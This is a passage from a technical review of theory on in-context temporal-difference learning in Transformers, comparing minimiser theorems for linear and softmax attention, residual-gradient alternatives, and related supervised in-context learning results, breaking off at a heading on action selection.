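Wang, Chandra and Zhang prove the same result for Monte Carlo training. The average return from a state is its true value, so the average error is the part of the value that $L$ layers leave out, $(\gamma K)^L v$, which is at most $\gamma^L\|v\|_\infty$ in any state. The gradient is the same as before because the network and prompt haven't changed. The product of the average error and the gradient again goes to zero, so the in-context TD weights also minimise the NEU of Monte Carlo training in the limit of infinite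 depth.

A stronger result holds for Monte Carlo training, because it does have an ordinary loss, the mean squared value error. Every estimate is within $\gamma^L\|v\|_\infty$ of the true value, so this loss is at most $\gamma^{2L}\|v\|_\infty^2$. It goes to zero, the lowest possible value, as the number of layers $L$ grows. The argument doesn't need the NEU, the restriction on the parameters or a bound on the gradient. It also gives a more useful figure at finite depth. With 30 layers, a discount factor of 0.9 and values of at most 10, the mean squared error is at most 0.18.

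The corollary helps explain why TD and Monte Carlo training ended at such similar weights. When the predictions are accurate, the average update is zero under both methods. The same would be true of any method that multiplies a prediction error by the gradient of the current estimate, provided that the error averages to zero when the predictions are accurate.

Residual gradient training doesn't meet this condition. Suppose a network already predicts the true values in the two-state process. From A, the TD error is 0.25 if the next state is A and −0.25 if it is B. TD multiplies both errors by the same gradient, so they cancel on average. The residual gradient method multiplies them by gradients that depend on the next state, so they generally don't cancel, and training moves the network away from the correct values.

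However, the argument depends mainly on the accuracy of the predictions, so other weights that predict equally well could also be minimisers. The argument also holds for any distribution of tasks with bounded rewards, even one that contains only a single task. Yet Wang, Blaser and colleagues found that in-context TD didn't emerge when the transition probabilities were the same in every task. Minimisation can't explain this result, because the in-context TD weights minimise the NEU in the limit whether or not the tasks vary.

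### A context that already contains the model

The most serious objection to the theorem is that the prompt describes the task completely, so the network is planning with a known model. Anyone with this information could calculate the values exactly by solving the linear equations $v=r+\gamma Kv$. The network solves them approximately, one step per layer, which textbooks call iterative policy evaluation and class as dynamic programming.

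In a comparison of theoretical work on in-context TD, Zhao, Mo and colleagues likewise list the minimiser theorem's setting as "known dynamics". They also compare the memory each construction needs for a task with 24 states. A prompt that records 2,000 sampled transitions takes 383 KiB, while the prompt from the minimiser theorem takes 4.79 KiB. The second prompt is smaller because it holds one column per state, however much experience went into finding the probabilities.

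In the theorem, the context is complete from the start, and the estimates improve with additional layers rather than with more context. Only the experiments show that the trained networks do better with longer contexts.

The proof doesn't carry over to sampled contexts as it stands. For example, given the short trajectory from A to B to B again, the network estimates the values of A and B as 1 and 0 at every depth. Under the true transition probabilities, the average TD error of these estimates is 0.25 in both states, and adding layers doesn't reduce it. The step of the proof in which the error shrinks by a factor of $\gamma$ per layer therefore fails. Such errors might cancel in the expected update across many contexts, but the proof doesn't show that they do.

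Wang, Chandra and Zhang suggest studying sampled states and transitions in future work. Xie, Chandra and colleagues call the known-dynamics assumption "restrictive" and analyse TD on a single sampled trajectory. Xie, Chen and colleagues prove a minimiser result for softmax attention.

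## Does the result hold for sampled data and softmax attention?

The minimiser result extends to sampled data and to softmax attention, but under conditions that the accompanying experiments don't satisfy. The group behind the earlier theorem proved these extensions in two papers from May 2026. Xie, Chandra and colleagues keep linear attention and use a sampled trajectory as the context. Xie, Chen and colleagues also use sampled trajectories, but with softmax attention.

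The earlier proof fails for sampled contexts because a deeper network can't remove the error from having too little data. Xie, Chandra and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring the loss on the context's own transitions, which excludes sampling error. Xie, Chen and colleagues let the context grow without limit, so sampling error disappears.

### Writing the weights into the prompt

In the layered construction, each layer performs one TD update, and the weight vector $w$ never appears in the prompt. Xie, Chandra and colleagues instead run a single linear-attention layer repeatedly. Each run appends a column with a new weight vector to the prompt, and the next run reads it. They call this chain of thought, after the technique in which a language model writes out intermediate steps before answering, though here the steps are vectors rather than text.

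The starting prompt is

$$Z_0=\begin{bmatrix}\phi_0&\cdots&\phi_{n-1}&0\\ \gamma\phi_1&\cdots&\gamma\phi_n&0\\ R_1&\cdots&R_n&1\\ 0&\cdots&0&w_0\end{bmatrix},\qquad w_0=0.$$

The first $n$ columns hold the sampled transitions. The 1 in the last column lets the layer read the rewards. In blocks of size $d$, $d$, 1 and $d$, the parameters are

$$P=\begin{bmatrix}0&0&0&0\\0&0&0&0\\0&0&0&0\\ \alpha I&0&0&0\end{bmatrix},\qquad Q=\begin{bmatrix}0&0&0&-I\\0&0&0&I\\0&0&1&0\\0&0&0&0\end{bmatrix}.$$

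With these matrices, the attention score between a transition and the newest weight vector $w_k$ is $R_{j+1}+\gamma w_k^\top\phi_{j+1}-w_k^\top\phi_j$, which is the TD error. Multiplying the transition's column by $P$ leaves only $\alpha\phi_j$, in the slot for weights. The layer multiplies the two, averages over the context and adds the result to $w_k$:

$$w_{k+1}=w_k+\frac{\alpha}{n}\sum_{j=0}^{n-1}\big(R_{j+1}+\gamma w_k^\top\phi_{j+1}-w_k^\top\phi_j\big)\phi_j.$$

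This is one batch TD update with step size $\alpha$. The score is the TD error, and the layer multiplies it by the features. The layered construction reverses these roles, since its score measures how similar two states are and the layer multiplies that score by a TD error stored in the prompt.

Older weight vectors stay in the prompt but don't affect later steps, because $P$ uses only the top $d$ rows, which are zero in the added columns. A single layer can therefore make any number of updates.

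On the short trajectory from A to B to B in the two-state example, with one-hot features and $\alpha=1$, the network writes $(0.5,0)$, then $(0.75,0)$, then $(0.875,0)$, and so on towards $(1,0)$. The layered network also got stuck at $(1,0)$ for lack of data.

### How far the error falls

Xie, Chandra and colleagues prove that something similar happens in general. They measure error with the mean-squared projected Bellman error, $\mathcal L(w)$. To compute it, one applies the Bellman operator to the value estimates, finds the closest values that the features can express, and takes the mean squared distance between those values and the original estimates. The error is zero only at the solution that TD would reach with unlimited data.

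If the context is long enough and the step size small enough, then with high probability, for every number of steps $k$,

$$\mathcal L(w_k)\le C\Big(\big(1-\tfrac{\alpha\mu}{2}\big)^k\mathcal L(w_0)+\varepsilon^2\Big).$$

Here $C$ and $\mu$ are positive constants that depend on the process and its features. The term containing $k$ shrinks geometrically in $k$. The $\varepsilon^2$ term is a floor set by the data. It falls roughly as $1/n$, ignoring logarithms, so doubling the context about halves it. Once the error is near this floor, more steps barely reduce the error.

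Consecutive states in a trajectory depend on each other, so $n$ transitions contain less information than $n$ independent samples. The proof cuts the trajectory into blocks and treats every other block as nearly independent. Blocks of length about $\log n$ are enough, so the loss of information is modest.

The new theorem improves on the earlier convergence result because it requires only one sampled trajectory and works with general features as well as one-hot ones.

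### A loss measured on the context itself

The minimiser theorem is weaker than the convergence theorem. The norm of the expected update (NEU), the loss in the 2025 proof, averages over everything the process might do. Xie, Chandra and colleagues replace that average with one over the $n$ transitions in the context, and call the result the empirical update norm:

$$J_k(\theta)=\Big\|\frac1n\sum_{j=0}^{n-1}\delta_{k,j}\,\nabla_\theta\big(w_k^\top\phi_j\big)\Big\|_2.$$

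Here $\delta_{k,j}$ is the TD error of transition $j$ after $k$ steps, and $w_k$ depends on the parameters $\theta$ because the network computes it. The training loss is the average of $J_k$ over a finite set of trajectories. Only the block $\alpha I$ in $P$ and the two identity blocks in $Q$ can vary, giving $3d^2$ free parameters. According to the theorem, with high probability, the loss at the TD weights goes to zero as $k$ goes to infinity.

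The proof rests on a factorisation. Write $G_k$ for the matrix of derivatives of $w_k$ with respect to the parameters. Then

$$J_k(\theta)=\Big\|G_k\cdot\frac1n\sum_{j=0}^{n-1}\delta_{k,j}\,\phi_j\Big\|_2.$$

Apart from the step size, the sum on the right is what batch TD adds to $w_k$ at its next step. As batch TD converges, this sum goes to zero, while $G_k$ stays bounded because the influence of early steps decays geometrically.

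The theorem therefore establishes little more than that TD converges on its own context. In the trajectory from A to B to B, the empirical update norm is zero at the estimates $(1,0)$, although they are wrong. The error would show up in a loss computed on fresh transitions, but it can't show up in this one. Xie, Chandra and colleagues also prove that the solution for each trajectory lies within the statistical floor, so the problem is smaller for long contexts.

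The theorem is also limited to datasets in which every trajectory comes from the same MRP under the same policy. The values are then the same in every trajectory, so a network could do well by memorising them, without learning from context. In the experiments of Wang, Blaser and colleagues, in-context TD did not emerge from training on this kind of dataset.

This restriction looks easier to remove than the reuse of transitions. The proof bounds the loss separately for each trajectory, so it should also hold for a finite collection of processes, as long as one step size works for all of them and every context is long enough.

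The result also depends on taking infinitely many steps. In the two-state example, the theorem allows a step size of at most 0.125. Even if the context matched the true probabilities exactly, 16 steps of that size would leave 60% of the initial error, averaged over the two states.

### Training the one-layer network

The experiment is closer to the original question than the theorem is, partly because its tasks varied. Xie, Chandra and colleagues trained the network on 5,000 random versions of Boyan's chain, the test environment from the earlier experiments, and repeated the training with ten random seeds. Each state had three features, each context held 30 transitions, and the network took 16 steps for every parameter update. According to their pseudocode, training used ordinary TD on rewards that came after the context, so the network had to predict something it hadn't seen.

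All 200 entries of $P$ and $Q$ were trainable, but the construction makes only ten of them nonzero. The average weights over the ten runs showed a block pattern close to the construction's, and the other entries stayed small.

Their stopping rule weakens this evidence somewhat. Every ten tasks, they compared the network's value estimates with the batch TD solution, and they ended a run after 30 consecutive checks with a mean squared error below 0.001. The comparison didn't influence the gradient, so it can't explain how the weights reached their final values. But a run could end because the network matched TD, so we don't know whether the weights would have kept those values under further training.

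### TD with softmax weights

The linear construction multiplies TD errors by inner products of features, which can be negative and of any size. Softmax weights are more restricted, so a single softmax head can't reproduce it in general. Xie, Chen and colleagues instead define a new algorithm that suits softmax, called weighted softmax TD:

$$v_{l+1}(S_j)=v_l(S_j)+\sum_{k=1}^{n}a_{jk}\big(R_k+\gamma v_l(S_k)-v_l(S_{k-1})\big),\qquad a_{jk}=\frac{\exp(\phi_j^\top\phi_{k-1})}{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\exp(\phi_j^\top\phi_{i-1})}.$$

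The algorithm keeps a value estimate for each state in the trajectory instead of a weight vector. Each update moves a state's estimate by a weighted average of all the observed TD errors, with more weight on transitions that began in similar states. The general definition allows any measure of similarity, and the construction uses the inner product. If each state attended only to its own visits, the algorithm would be tabular TD, which learns a separate value for every state.

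In the two-state example with one-hot features, a state's score is 1 with itself and 0 with the other state. If both states are equally common, each gives 73% of its attention to itself and 27% to the other. If the context is also long enough for its averages to be exact, the estimates for A and B are 0.73 and 0.27 after one layer and 1.11 and 0.39 after two, and they converge to 1.5 and 0.5. Ordinary TD gives 1 and 0 after its first update. The softmax version at first credits B with some of A's reward, and later layers correct this.

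The prompt is simpler than in the linear constructions because it doesn't require placing a state beside its successor or multiplying anything by $\gamma$ in advance. Each column contains a state's features, the reward that followed and two empty slots for values.

Each layer has two attention heads. The current-value head computes the TD error of every transition, averages these errors with the softmax weights and updates each state's value. The target-value head repeats the calculation, multiplies the result by $\gamma$ and moves it one column to the left. Each state's column then also holds the discounted value of its successor, which the next layer uses to compute TD errors.

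Xie, Chen and colleagues show that the two heads are equivalent to one softmax head followed by a fixed shift, an operation that comes from video models. The designers set the shift and the discount factor, and training doesn't change either. So the layer uses standard softmax attention but is not a standard Transformer layer. Its architecture now pairs each state with its successor, which the prompt did before.

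With weights set by hand, a 15-layer network of this kind estimated values on 300 random tasks, and its average error fell as the context grew. Other constructions use softmax differently. Zhao and colleagues write the attention weights into the prompt beforehand. This reproduces ordinary TD to within rounding error, but the network doesn't compute which states are similar itself. Mo and colleagues use softmax attention to compare actions and a linear layer to update the values.

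### How concentrated the attention must be

The convergence proof assumes that each state's attention to itself, summed over all its visits, is more than $(1+\gamma)/2$ of its total attention. This threshold is 75% for a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.5, 95% for 0.9 and 99.5% for 0.99.

One can derive the threshold by following the errors through a layer. Suppose a state gives a share $a$ of its attention to itself. After the update, a fraction $1-a$ of its own error remains. The errors of other states enter with a total weight of $1-a$, and the errors of successor states enter with a total weight of $\gamma$. In the worst case these all add up, so the largest error is multiplied by at most

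$$2(1-a)+\gamma,$$

which is below 1 only if $a>(1+\gamma)/2$.

The assumption is sufficient but not necessary. In the two-state example, the share is 73%, just under the required 75%, yet each layer still multiplies the largest error by at most 0.54. This is because the errors from other states and from successors have opposite signs and nearly cancel, which the worst-case calculation doesn't take into account.

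Under the assumption, and for contexts that visit every state, Xie, Chen and colleagues prove that with high probability

$$\|v_L-v\|_\infty\le(1-c)^L\|v\|_\infty+C\sqrt{\frac{\log(C'/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $c$ is a safety margin above the threshold, $\delta$ is the allowed probability of failure, and $C$ and $C'$ are constants. As in the chain-of-thought theorem, the error falls geometrically to a floor set by the context length. But attention can't exceed 100%, so with a discount factor of 0.9 the margin $c$ is below 0.05. The guaranteed improvement is less than 5% per layer, and halving the error takes at least 14 layers.

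The assumption is also hard to satisfy with ordinary features. With two equally common states and a discount factor of 0.9, each state's score with itself must exceed its score with the other by more than 2.94. In the experiment, each state's features are four random numbers between −1 and 1, so its score with itself averages 1.33 and its score with another state averages zero. Some tasks will contain two states with almost identical features, so the assumption can't hold for the whole task distribution. Training can help by scaling up the scores, which sharpens the attention, but no finite scale would be enough for every task.

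### Why the context has to grow before the depth

For the minimiser theorem, Xie, Chen and colleagues return to the NEU. They avoid both weaknesses of the chain-of-thought theorem by drawing tasks from a distribution instead of using a single process, and by taking the TD error from the transition after the context instead of reusing data. The free parameters, which all layers share, are the $d\times d$ matrix that determines the attention scores and the three coefficients on the reward, the successor's value and the current value.

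If every task satisfies the attention assumption with the same margin, and the context is longer than some minimum, the NEU at the constructed weights is at most

$$C_1\Big[(1-c)^L+\sqrt{\frac{\log n}{n}}\Big]+C_2\,\frac{L(2+\gamma)^{2L}}{n}.$$

The bracket contains an error from limited depth and an error from limited data. The term after it comes from unrepresentative contexts, where the trajectory visits states in such unusual proportions that the layers no longer shrink the error. In the worst case, each layer then multiplies the estimates by $2+\gamma$, and the gradient grows in the same way. The proof bounds the probability of such contexts by $1/n$, but their contribution could still be very large in a deep network.

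With a discount factor of 0.9 and three layers, $L(2+\gamma)^{2L}$ is about 1,800. If we ignore the constant $C_2$, the context would need about 180,000 transitions to reduce this term to 0.01. With ten layers, $L(2+\gamma)^{2L}$ is about 18 billion, and the context would need about 1.8 trillion transitions.

For a fixed context length, the bound goes to infinity as the number of layers grows. Xie, Chen and colleagues therefore first let the context length go to infinity at a fixed depth, which leaves only $C_1(1-c)^L$, and then let the depth go to infinity. The constructed weights are a global minimiser in that double limit.

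The theorem gives no useful guarantee for a network that anyone could build. Since $c$ is below 0.05, it takes at least 90 layers to bring $(1-c)^L$ under 0.01. At 90 layers, the context would need around $10^{87}$ transitions to bring the last term under 0.01 as well. The true NEU may be far smaller than the bound, because the bound uses the worst case for every unrepresentative context.

One step of the proof also needs a small correction. It treats the two estimates compared in the loss as if they came from the same context, but they come from different contexts because the window moves forward by one transition between the query and its successor. The conclusion still holds, because the convergence theorem applies to each context separately, so both sets of estimates are close to the true values.

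### The softmax experiment

Xie, Chen and colleagues trained a three-layer network with shared parameters on 3,000 random versions of Boyan's chain, with five random seeds. Each context held only ten transitions, and the discount factor was 0.9. At that context length, the last term of the bound is about 180 before it is multiplied by its constant, so the theorem can't explain the outcome. They also generated the rewards so that the true values were a linear function of the features.

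They scored how closely the learned weights matched the construction, on a scale from 0 to 1. One score measures how well the coefficients on the reward, the successor's value and the current value match the signs plus, plus and minus, and how similar they are in size. Another measures how close the matrix for attention scores is to a multiple of the identity. The learned weights showed both patterns clearly.

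The networks also learned to concentrate their attention. The score for the attention matrix was high almost throughout, whereas the score for the three coefficients began to rise only after the average column gave an intermediate share of its attention to itself. This suggests that a network must distinguish states before it can use TD errors, and it gives the attention assumption some empirical support. However, the assumption requires every state to pass the threshold, and an average can't show whether every state does.

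The published weights come from the point in each run at which they best matched the construction, rather than from the end of training, and the training curves stop at the same point. Both choices make the match look better than it might otherwise. If the weights later drifted away, these plots wouldn't show it. This matters because training should settle at a minimiser, which is part of what makes one interesting.

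Xie, Chen and colleagues also fixed many entries of the two parameter matrices in advance. With four features, 30 of the 98 entries could change. The fixed zeros prevented the network from overwriting features or rewards and made the attention scores depend on features alone. This is less restrictive than the theorem, which leaves 19 numbers free, but more restrictive than the chain-of-thought experiment, which fixed no entries.

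In a further test, the researchers freed another 24 entries of the attention matrix, and the pattern still appeared. But to speed up training, they forced each column to place a large share of its attention on itself, rising from 68% to 80%. This supplied much of the concentration that the network would otherwise have had to learn.

### How the three results compare

None of the three minimiser theorems covers varied tasks with a sampled context of fixed length, which is what the two 2026 experiments used.

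| | Wang, Chandra and Zhang | Xie, Chandra and colleagues | Xie, Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | Linear, in looped layers | Linear, one layer run repeatedly | Softmax with a fixed shift, in looped layers |
| Data in the prompt | Every state once, with exact transition probabilities | One sampled trajectory | One sampled trajectory |
| Tasks in the minimiser theorem | A distribution of MRPs | One MRP under one policy | A distribution of MRPs that all satisfy the attention assumption |
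| Loss | NEU | Empirical update norm on the context's own transitions | NEU, using the transition after the context |
| Limit taken | Infinite depth | Infinitely many steps, with a long enough context | Infinite context, then infinite depth |
| Accuracy of the value estimates | Exact in the limit | Within a statistical floor of the TD solution | Within a statistical floor of the true values |
| Weights shown to minimise the loss | In-context TD | Batch TD by chain of thought | Weighted softmax TD |

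## Does being a minimiser explain why training finds these weights?

Being a minimiser explains only a small part of why training finds these weights. The theorems show that training could stop at the in-context TD weights in a very deep network, but it could also stop at many other weights, including ones that ignore the context. Research on supervised learning also shows that networks can learn from context for a while even when another solution has a lower loss.

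### What a zero NEU establishes

Xie, Chen and colleagues justify using the norm of the expected update (NEU) as a loss by pointing out that its zeros are the fixed points of TD training. Training can settle only at such a point, so the theorem is a useful check. If the NEU at the in-context TD weights had stayed large in deep networks, training couldn't have settled there.

However, a resting point can be a bad one. This is easiest to see for Monte Carlo training, which is gradient descent on the mean squared value error $E(\theta)$, averaged over tasks. The expected update is half the negative gradient of $E$, so the NEU is

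$$J'(\theta)=\tfrac12\,\|\nabla_\theta E(\theta)\|_1 .$$

This is zero at every critical point of $E$, whether it is a minimum, a maximum or a saddle point.

If every entry of $P$ and $Q$ is zero, for example, the network estimates every value as zero, whatever the context. Changing either matrix has no effect while the other is zero, so the gradient vanishes and the NEU is exactly zero at any depth, under both TD and Monte Carlo training. The in-context TD weights have an NEU of about 0.30 in the two-state example with three layers, so at realistic depths a network that ignores its context scores better on this loss than one that runs TD.

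Wang, Chandra and Zhang exclude the all-zero weights from their theorem by fixing the corner of $P$ at 1. But Wang, Blaser and colleagues left all 162 entries free in their main experiment, which allowed the all-zero weights. Training from small random weights moves away from the all-zero weights because changing $P$ and $Q$ together improves the predictions. We can't see this from the size of the average update there.

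A good reply to this objection is that, with exact transition probabilities in the prompt, the in-context TD weights also drive the value error itself to zero as the number of layers grows, so in the limit they can't be a bad critical point. This is a much better reason to call them minimisers than a vanishing NEU, but it doesn't distinguish them from any other weights that do the same.

### Other weights pass the same test

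The simplest alternative is TD with a smaller step size. In the parameter space of the theorem, multiply the block $A$ of the in-context TD weights by a number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. Each layer then computes

$$w_{l+1}=w_l+\alpha\,(r+\gamma Kw_l-w_l),$$

where $K$ holds the transition probabilities and $r$ the rewards. The true values are still the only fixed point. The average TD error after $L$ layers is at most $(1-\alpha(1-\gamma))^L$ times the largest reward, so it still goes to zero, only more slowly.

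Zhao and colleagues made this point about step sizes in October 2026. They noted that every $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 minimises a loss that depends only on the converged output, and concluded that such a loss can't identify the TD update rule.

A different algorithm passes the test as well. Take the residual gradient weights, again with step size $\alpha$:

$$u=0,\qquad A=\alpha\begin{bmatrix}-I&I\\I&-I\end{bmatrix}.$$

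They lie in the same parameter space, which leaves all of $A$ free. With exact transition probabilities in the prompt, each layer computes

$$w_{l+1}=w_l+\alpha\,(I-\gamma K)^\top\big(r-(I-\gamma K)w_l\big).$$

This is gradient descent on $\tfrac12\|r-(I-\gamma K)w\|^2$. The matrix $I-\gamma K$ is invertible, so the only minimum is at the true values.

With sampled next states, the residual gradient method would converge to 1.4 and 0.6 in the two-state example instead of 1.5 and 0.5. The theorem's prompt avoids this error because it contains the average next state rather than a sample.

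The average TD errors $\delta_l=r-(I-\gamma K)w_l$ now follow

$$\delta_{l+1}=B\,\delta_l,\qquad B=I-\alpha(I-\gamma K)(I-\gamma K)^\top .$$

If $\alpha\le 1/(1+\gamma\sqrt n)^2$, every eigenvalue of $B$ lies between 0 and $\rho=1-\alpha(1-\gamma)^2/n$, which is below 1. The same step size therefore works for every task with $n$ states. With five states and a discount factor of 0.9, a step size of 0.11 is small enough.

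As in the original proof, we also need to show that the gradient doesn't grow too fast as the error shrinks. If we change $A$ slightly, layer $i$ alters the bottom row of the prompt by an amount proportional to the TD errors there, which have shrunk by a factor of $\rho^i$. Each later layer multiplies this change by $B$. After $l$ layers the combined change is at most a constant times $l\rho^{\,l-1}$, and the sum of these terms over all layers is finite. If we change $u$ instead, most of the effects of successive layers cancel, leaving a sum of terms proportional to $B^l$, which also converges. The gradient therefore has a bound that doesn't depend on depth, so the NEU goes to zero as the error shrinks.

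So the residual gradient weights are a global minimiser in exactly the sense in which the in-context TD weights are. They drive the value error to zero too, so the stronger argument doesn't separate the two algorithms either. The two-state example shows how the NEU falls for each of them when it is the only training task:

| Weights | 3 layers | 10 layers | 30 layers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| TD, step size 1 | 0.30 | 0.0043 | 0.000000004 |
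| TD, step size 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.0013 |
| Residual gradient, step size 1 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.0013 |

(The last two rows agree because this example is so symmetric. They would generally differ.)

The minimiser theorem would still be true if the networks in the experiments had learned the residual gradient method, so it can't explain why they learned TD instead.

### What could favour TD

Limited depth is probably the main reason. The two algorithms perform equally well only as the number of layers goes to infinity, and TD's advantage after three layers, shown earlier, persists in much deeper networks when future rewards matter more. With a discount factor of 0.9 in the two-state example, thirty layers of TD would leave about 4% of the error that the two states share. The same number of residual gradient layers would leave 74% with a step size of 1, and more than half even at the largest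 stable step size.

Sampling noise also puts the residual gradient method at a disadvantage, because it gives the method the wrong target. This may have mattered in the experiments of Wang, Blaser and colleagues, who used sampled transitions. But noise can't be the whole explanation, because TD also appeared when Wang, Chandra and Zhang trained on exact transition probabilities, which give the residual gradient method the right target.

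The start of training may push in the same direction. Suppose $A$ starts near zero and $u$ at zero, and the rewards are independent with mean zero. To first order, only the two left-hand blocks of $A$ affect the estimate for the query. Let $N=(I-\gamma K)^{-1}$, so that $N_{qq}$ is the expected discounted number of visits to state $q$, starting from $q$. Working out the first average update of Monte Carlo training gives a push on the diagonal entries for state $q$ proportional to

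$$-N_{qq}\ \text{ in the top left block},\qquad -(N_{qq}-1)\ \text{ in the bottom left block}.$$

Under TD training, the pushes are proportional to $-1$ and $-\gamma K_{qq}$. Both algorithms need negative diagonal entries in the top left block. The residual gradient method also needs positive ones in the bottom left, and neither training rule provides them. In the two-state example, training pushes the bottom left entries in the wrong direction for that method. This push is a third as strong as the one on the top left under Monte Carlo training, and a quarter as strong under TD. These results cover only the first steps, and later updates could reverse the push.

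Even so, training doesn't necessarily recover the exact TD weights. Zhao and colleagues trained a 30-layer network on 2,400 tasks with 24 states each. They held $P$ fixed and trained only the two blocks of $Q$ that TD uses, so the network couldn't implement the residual gradient method. One of their losses compared the final estimate with a target built from the network's own estimates, much as TD does. With this loss, training stopped at an error of 0.51, on a scale where the initial weights have an error of about 1.

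The final estimates were still within 0.04 of TD's on new tasks. The estimates in earlier layers were much further off, by about 0.50 after the first layer. The diagonal entries settled near $-0.81$ and $0.82$ instead of $-1$ and $1$, which corresponds to a smaller step size, but most of the weight error came from small off-diagonal entries. Supervising the estimates at every layer reduced the error to 0.074 after the same 6,000 steps and to 0.0033 after 20,000.

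Wang, Chandra and Zhang's rescaled pictures would hide a difference in step size. The pictures are good evidence that the networks learned something of the TD form, but weaker evidence that training found the particular weights in the theorem.

### What is known for supervised learning

Theory has got further with in-context regression, where the context holds input-output pairs and the network predicts the output for a new input.

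*One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) proves that, for one layer of linear attention, every global minimiser performs one step of gradient descent on the context, and that only one learning rate is optimal. The RL theorem lacks this kind of uniqueness, which depends on finite depth, because a whole range of step sizes gives the same answer after infinitely many steps.

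The results are weaker for networks with more layers. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (Ahn, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) also identifies the global minimum for one layer, which performs one step of preconditioned gradient descent. For deeper networks, it shows only that certain critical points of the loss perform several such steps. Logically, this is much like showing that the NEU is zero.

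Convergence needs a separate argument. *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (2023), by Zhang, Frei and Bartlett, proves that gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps, reaches a global minimum for one linear layer. The initial weights must be small enough and have a particular form, with several blocks set to zero. Training keeps those blocks at zero, much as TD training preserves the invariant set of Wang, Blaser and colleagues. However, the RL analysis does not show where training goes from within its invariant set. That set has only three free numbers, so it looks like a natural place to begin such a proof.

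The supervised-learning result closest to the work on looped RL networks is in *Can Looped Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent for In-context Learning?*. Gatmiry and colleagues restrict the weights to a sparse pattern, as Wang, Chandra and Zhang later did, but they also prove that training converges. Their proof relies mainly on a gradient dominance condition, under which the gradient can be small only where the loss is close to its minimum. If this condition held for value prediction, a small NEU would imply that the error is close to its minimum. It fails when the weights are unrestricted, because the gradient is zero at the all-zero weights even though the error there is large.

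Even this result's guarantee gets worse with every extra loop. According to *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought* (2025), the guaranteed loss is of order $d^{5/2}L\,4^L/\sqrt n$, for $d$ features, $L$ loops and $n$ examples. At ten loops, the factor $L\,4^L$ is about ten million. A single layer can reach a loss of order $d^2/n$. So the theorem shows that training can find a multi-step algorithm, but not that the extra steps help.

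More recent work covers softmax attention but relies on specially designed training procedures. *Training Dynamics of Softmax Self-Attention* (2026) obtains fast global convergence by preconditioning the training updates. *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026) trains one softmax layer to match a single gradient step and then applies that layer repeatedly. Because a teacher supplies the update as a training target, this second approach leaves open the hardest question, whether training would find the update without being given it. The convergence proof for control in *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement* also relies on a teacher, and it holds only near the target weights.

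Several analyses find that the outcome depends on where training starts. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) studies linear attention with small initial weights aligned with the structure of the tasks. Training then only rescales features along fixed directions, at speeds set by the initial weights and the strength of each direction in the training tasks. *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression* (2025) similarly reduces training to an equation for a single number, after fixing the size of two weight matrices. These analyses explain the path training takes through the parameters, which a statement about minimisers can't do.

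### Memorising tasks instead of learning from context

A network trained repeatedly on the same tasks can also lower its loss by storing those tasks in its weights and using the context only to identify the current task.

The number of different training tasks largely determines whether training finds weights that work only on those tasks or weights that also work on new ones. In *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026), a model trained on 10 tasks steadily reduced its training loss while its loss on new tasks rose. With 100 tasks, the loss on new tasks fell throughout training. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026) varied the number of tasks from 24 to 192, with the total fixed at 1.2 million training prompts, and found that training on more tasks narrowed the performance gap between familiar and new tasks. For one of the two kinds of learner it studied, the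 gap narrowed partly because accuracy on the familiar tasks fell.

There may be a sharp threshold in the number of training tasks. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) estimates that above about 7,000 tasks, its model settles on a general solution and never memorises the tasks. Below the threshold, the time the model takes to memorise them grows roughly as the inverse square of the distance to the threshold. By that formula, memorisation would take 25 times as long with 6,300 tasks as with 3,500. Someone who stopped training early could easily mistake the 6,300-task model for a permanent in-context learner.

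In-context learning can also appear during training and then fade, which researchers call transience. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025), a network first classified new examples using the labelled examples in its context. Later it relied on associations stored in its weights and used the context only to see which labels were possible. The two strategies coexisted between about 3 million and 20 million training sequences. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) reports transience in several other settings, including one with a one-layer Transformer, so it isn't limited to one architecture or task.

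The hypothesis that in-context learning emerges because it minimises the loss doesn't easily explain why it can be transient. In these cases in-context learning emerged and was then replaced as training continued, so it seems to have been an easily reached solution on the way to a better one. Weights that learn from context can therefore emerge without minimising the loss. The residual gradient weights also show that being a minimiser isn't enough for training to find them.

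How far this applies to in-context TD is unclear. The main experiments drew a new random task each time and never repeated one. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) makes the same observation about its own classification experiments, which used over 400 million labelling rules, far too many to memorise. One wouldn't expect transience under such conditions. The failures that Wang, Blaser and colleagues reported with fixed transition probabilities or features suggest that value prediction has its own shortcuts, but nobody has checked whether in-context TD appeared briefly in those runs before something else replaced it.

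### What a full explanation would need

Monte Carlo training looks like the best place to start. It has an ordinary loss, and its targets are the true values plus noise, so it is a supervised problem with an unusual prompt. The methods used for regression might carry over. The main new difficulty is that the values depend on the transition probabilities through the inverse of $I-\gamma K$, which no fixed number of layers computes exactly. TD updates don't descend any fixed loss, so for TD training one would have to find some other quantity that shrinks during training, or follow the updates directly.

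Either way, the analysis would have to work at a finite depth, because that is where TD has an advantage over the alternatives. It should start from ordinary random weights with all entries free, and predict both the step size and the pattern of the weights. It should also predict when in-context TD fails to appear, which the present theorem can't do.

Experiments could test some of this before anyone proves it. One could train on fixed pools of MRPs of different sizes, continuing long after the TD pattern appears and recording the unscaled weights. If the pattern faded with small pools but lasted with large ones, task variety would explain its emergence better than the fact that it is a minimiser.

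## What has been proved for choosing actions?

To choose actions well, a network has to improve a policy as well as evaluate it. The hypothesis covers only ordinary RL losses, but most proofs about control are for networks trained to copy an expert's actions or an RL algorithm's updates. A smaller group of proofs uses a loss that penalises regret, which is closer to an ordinary RL loss.

### Copying an expert's actions

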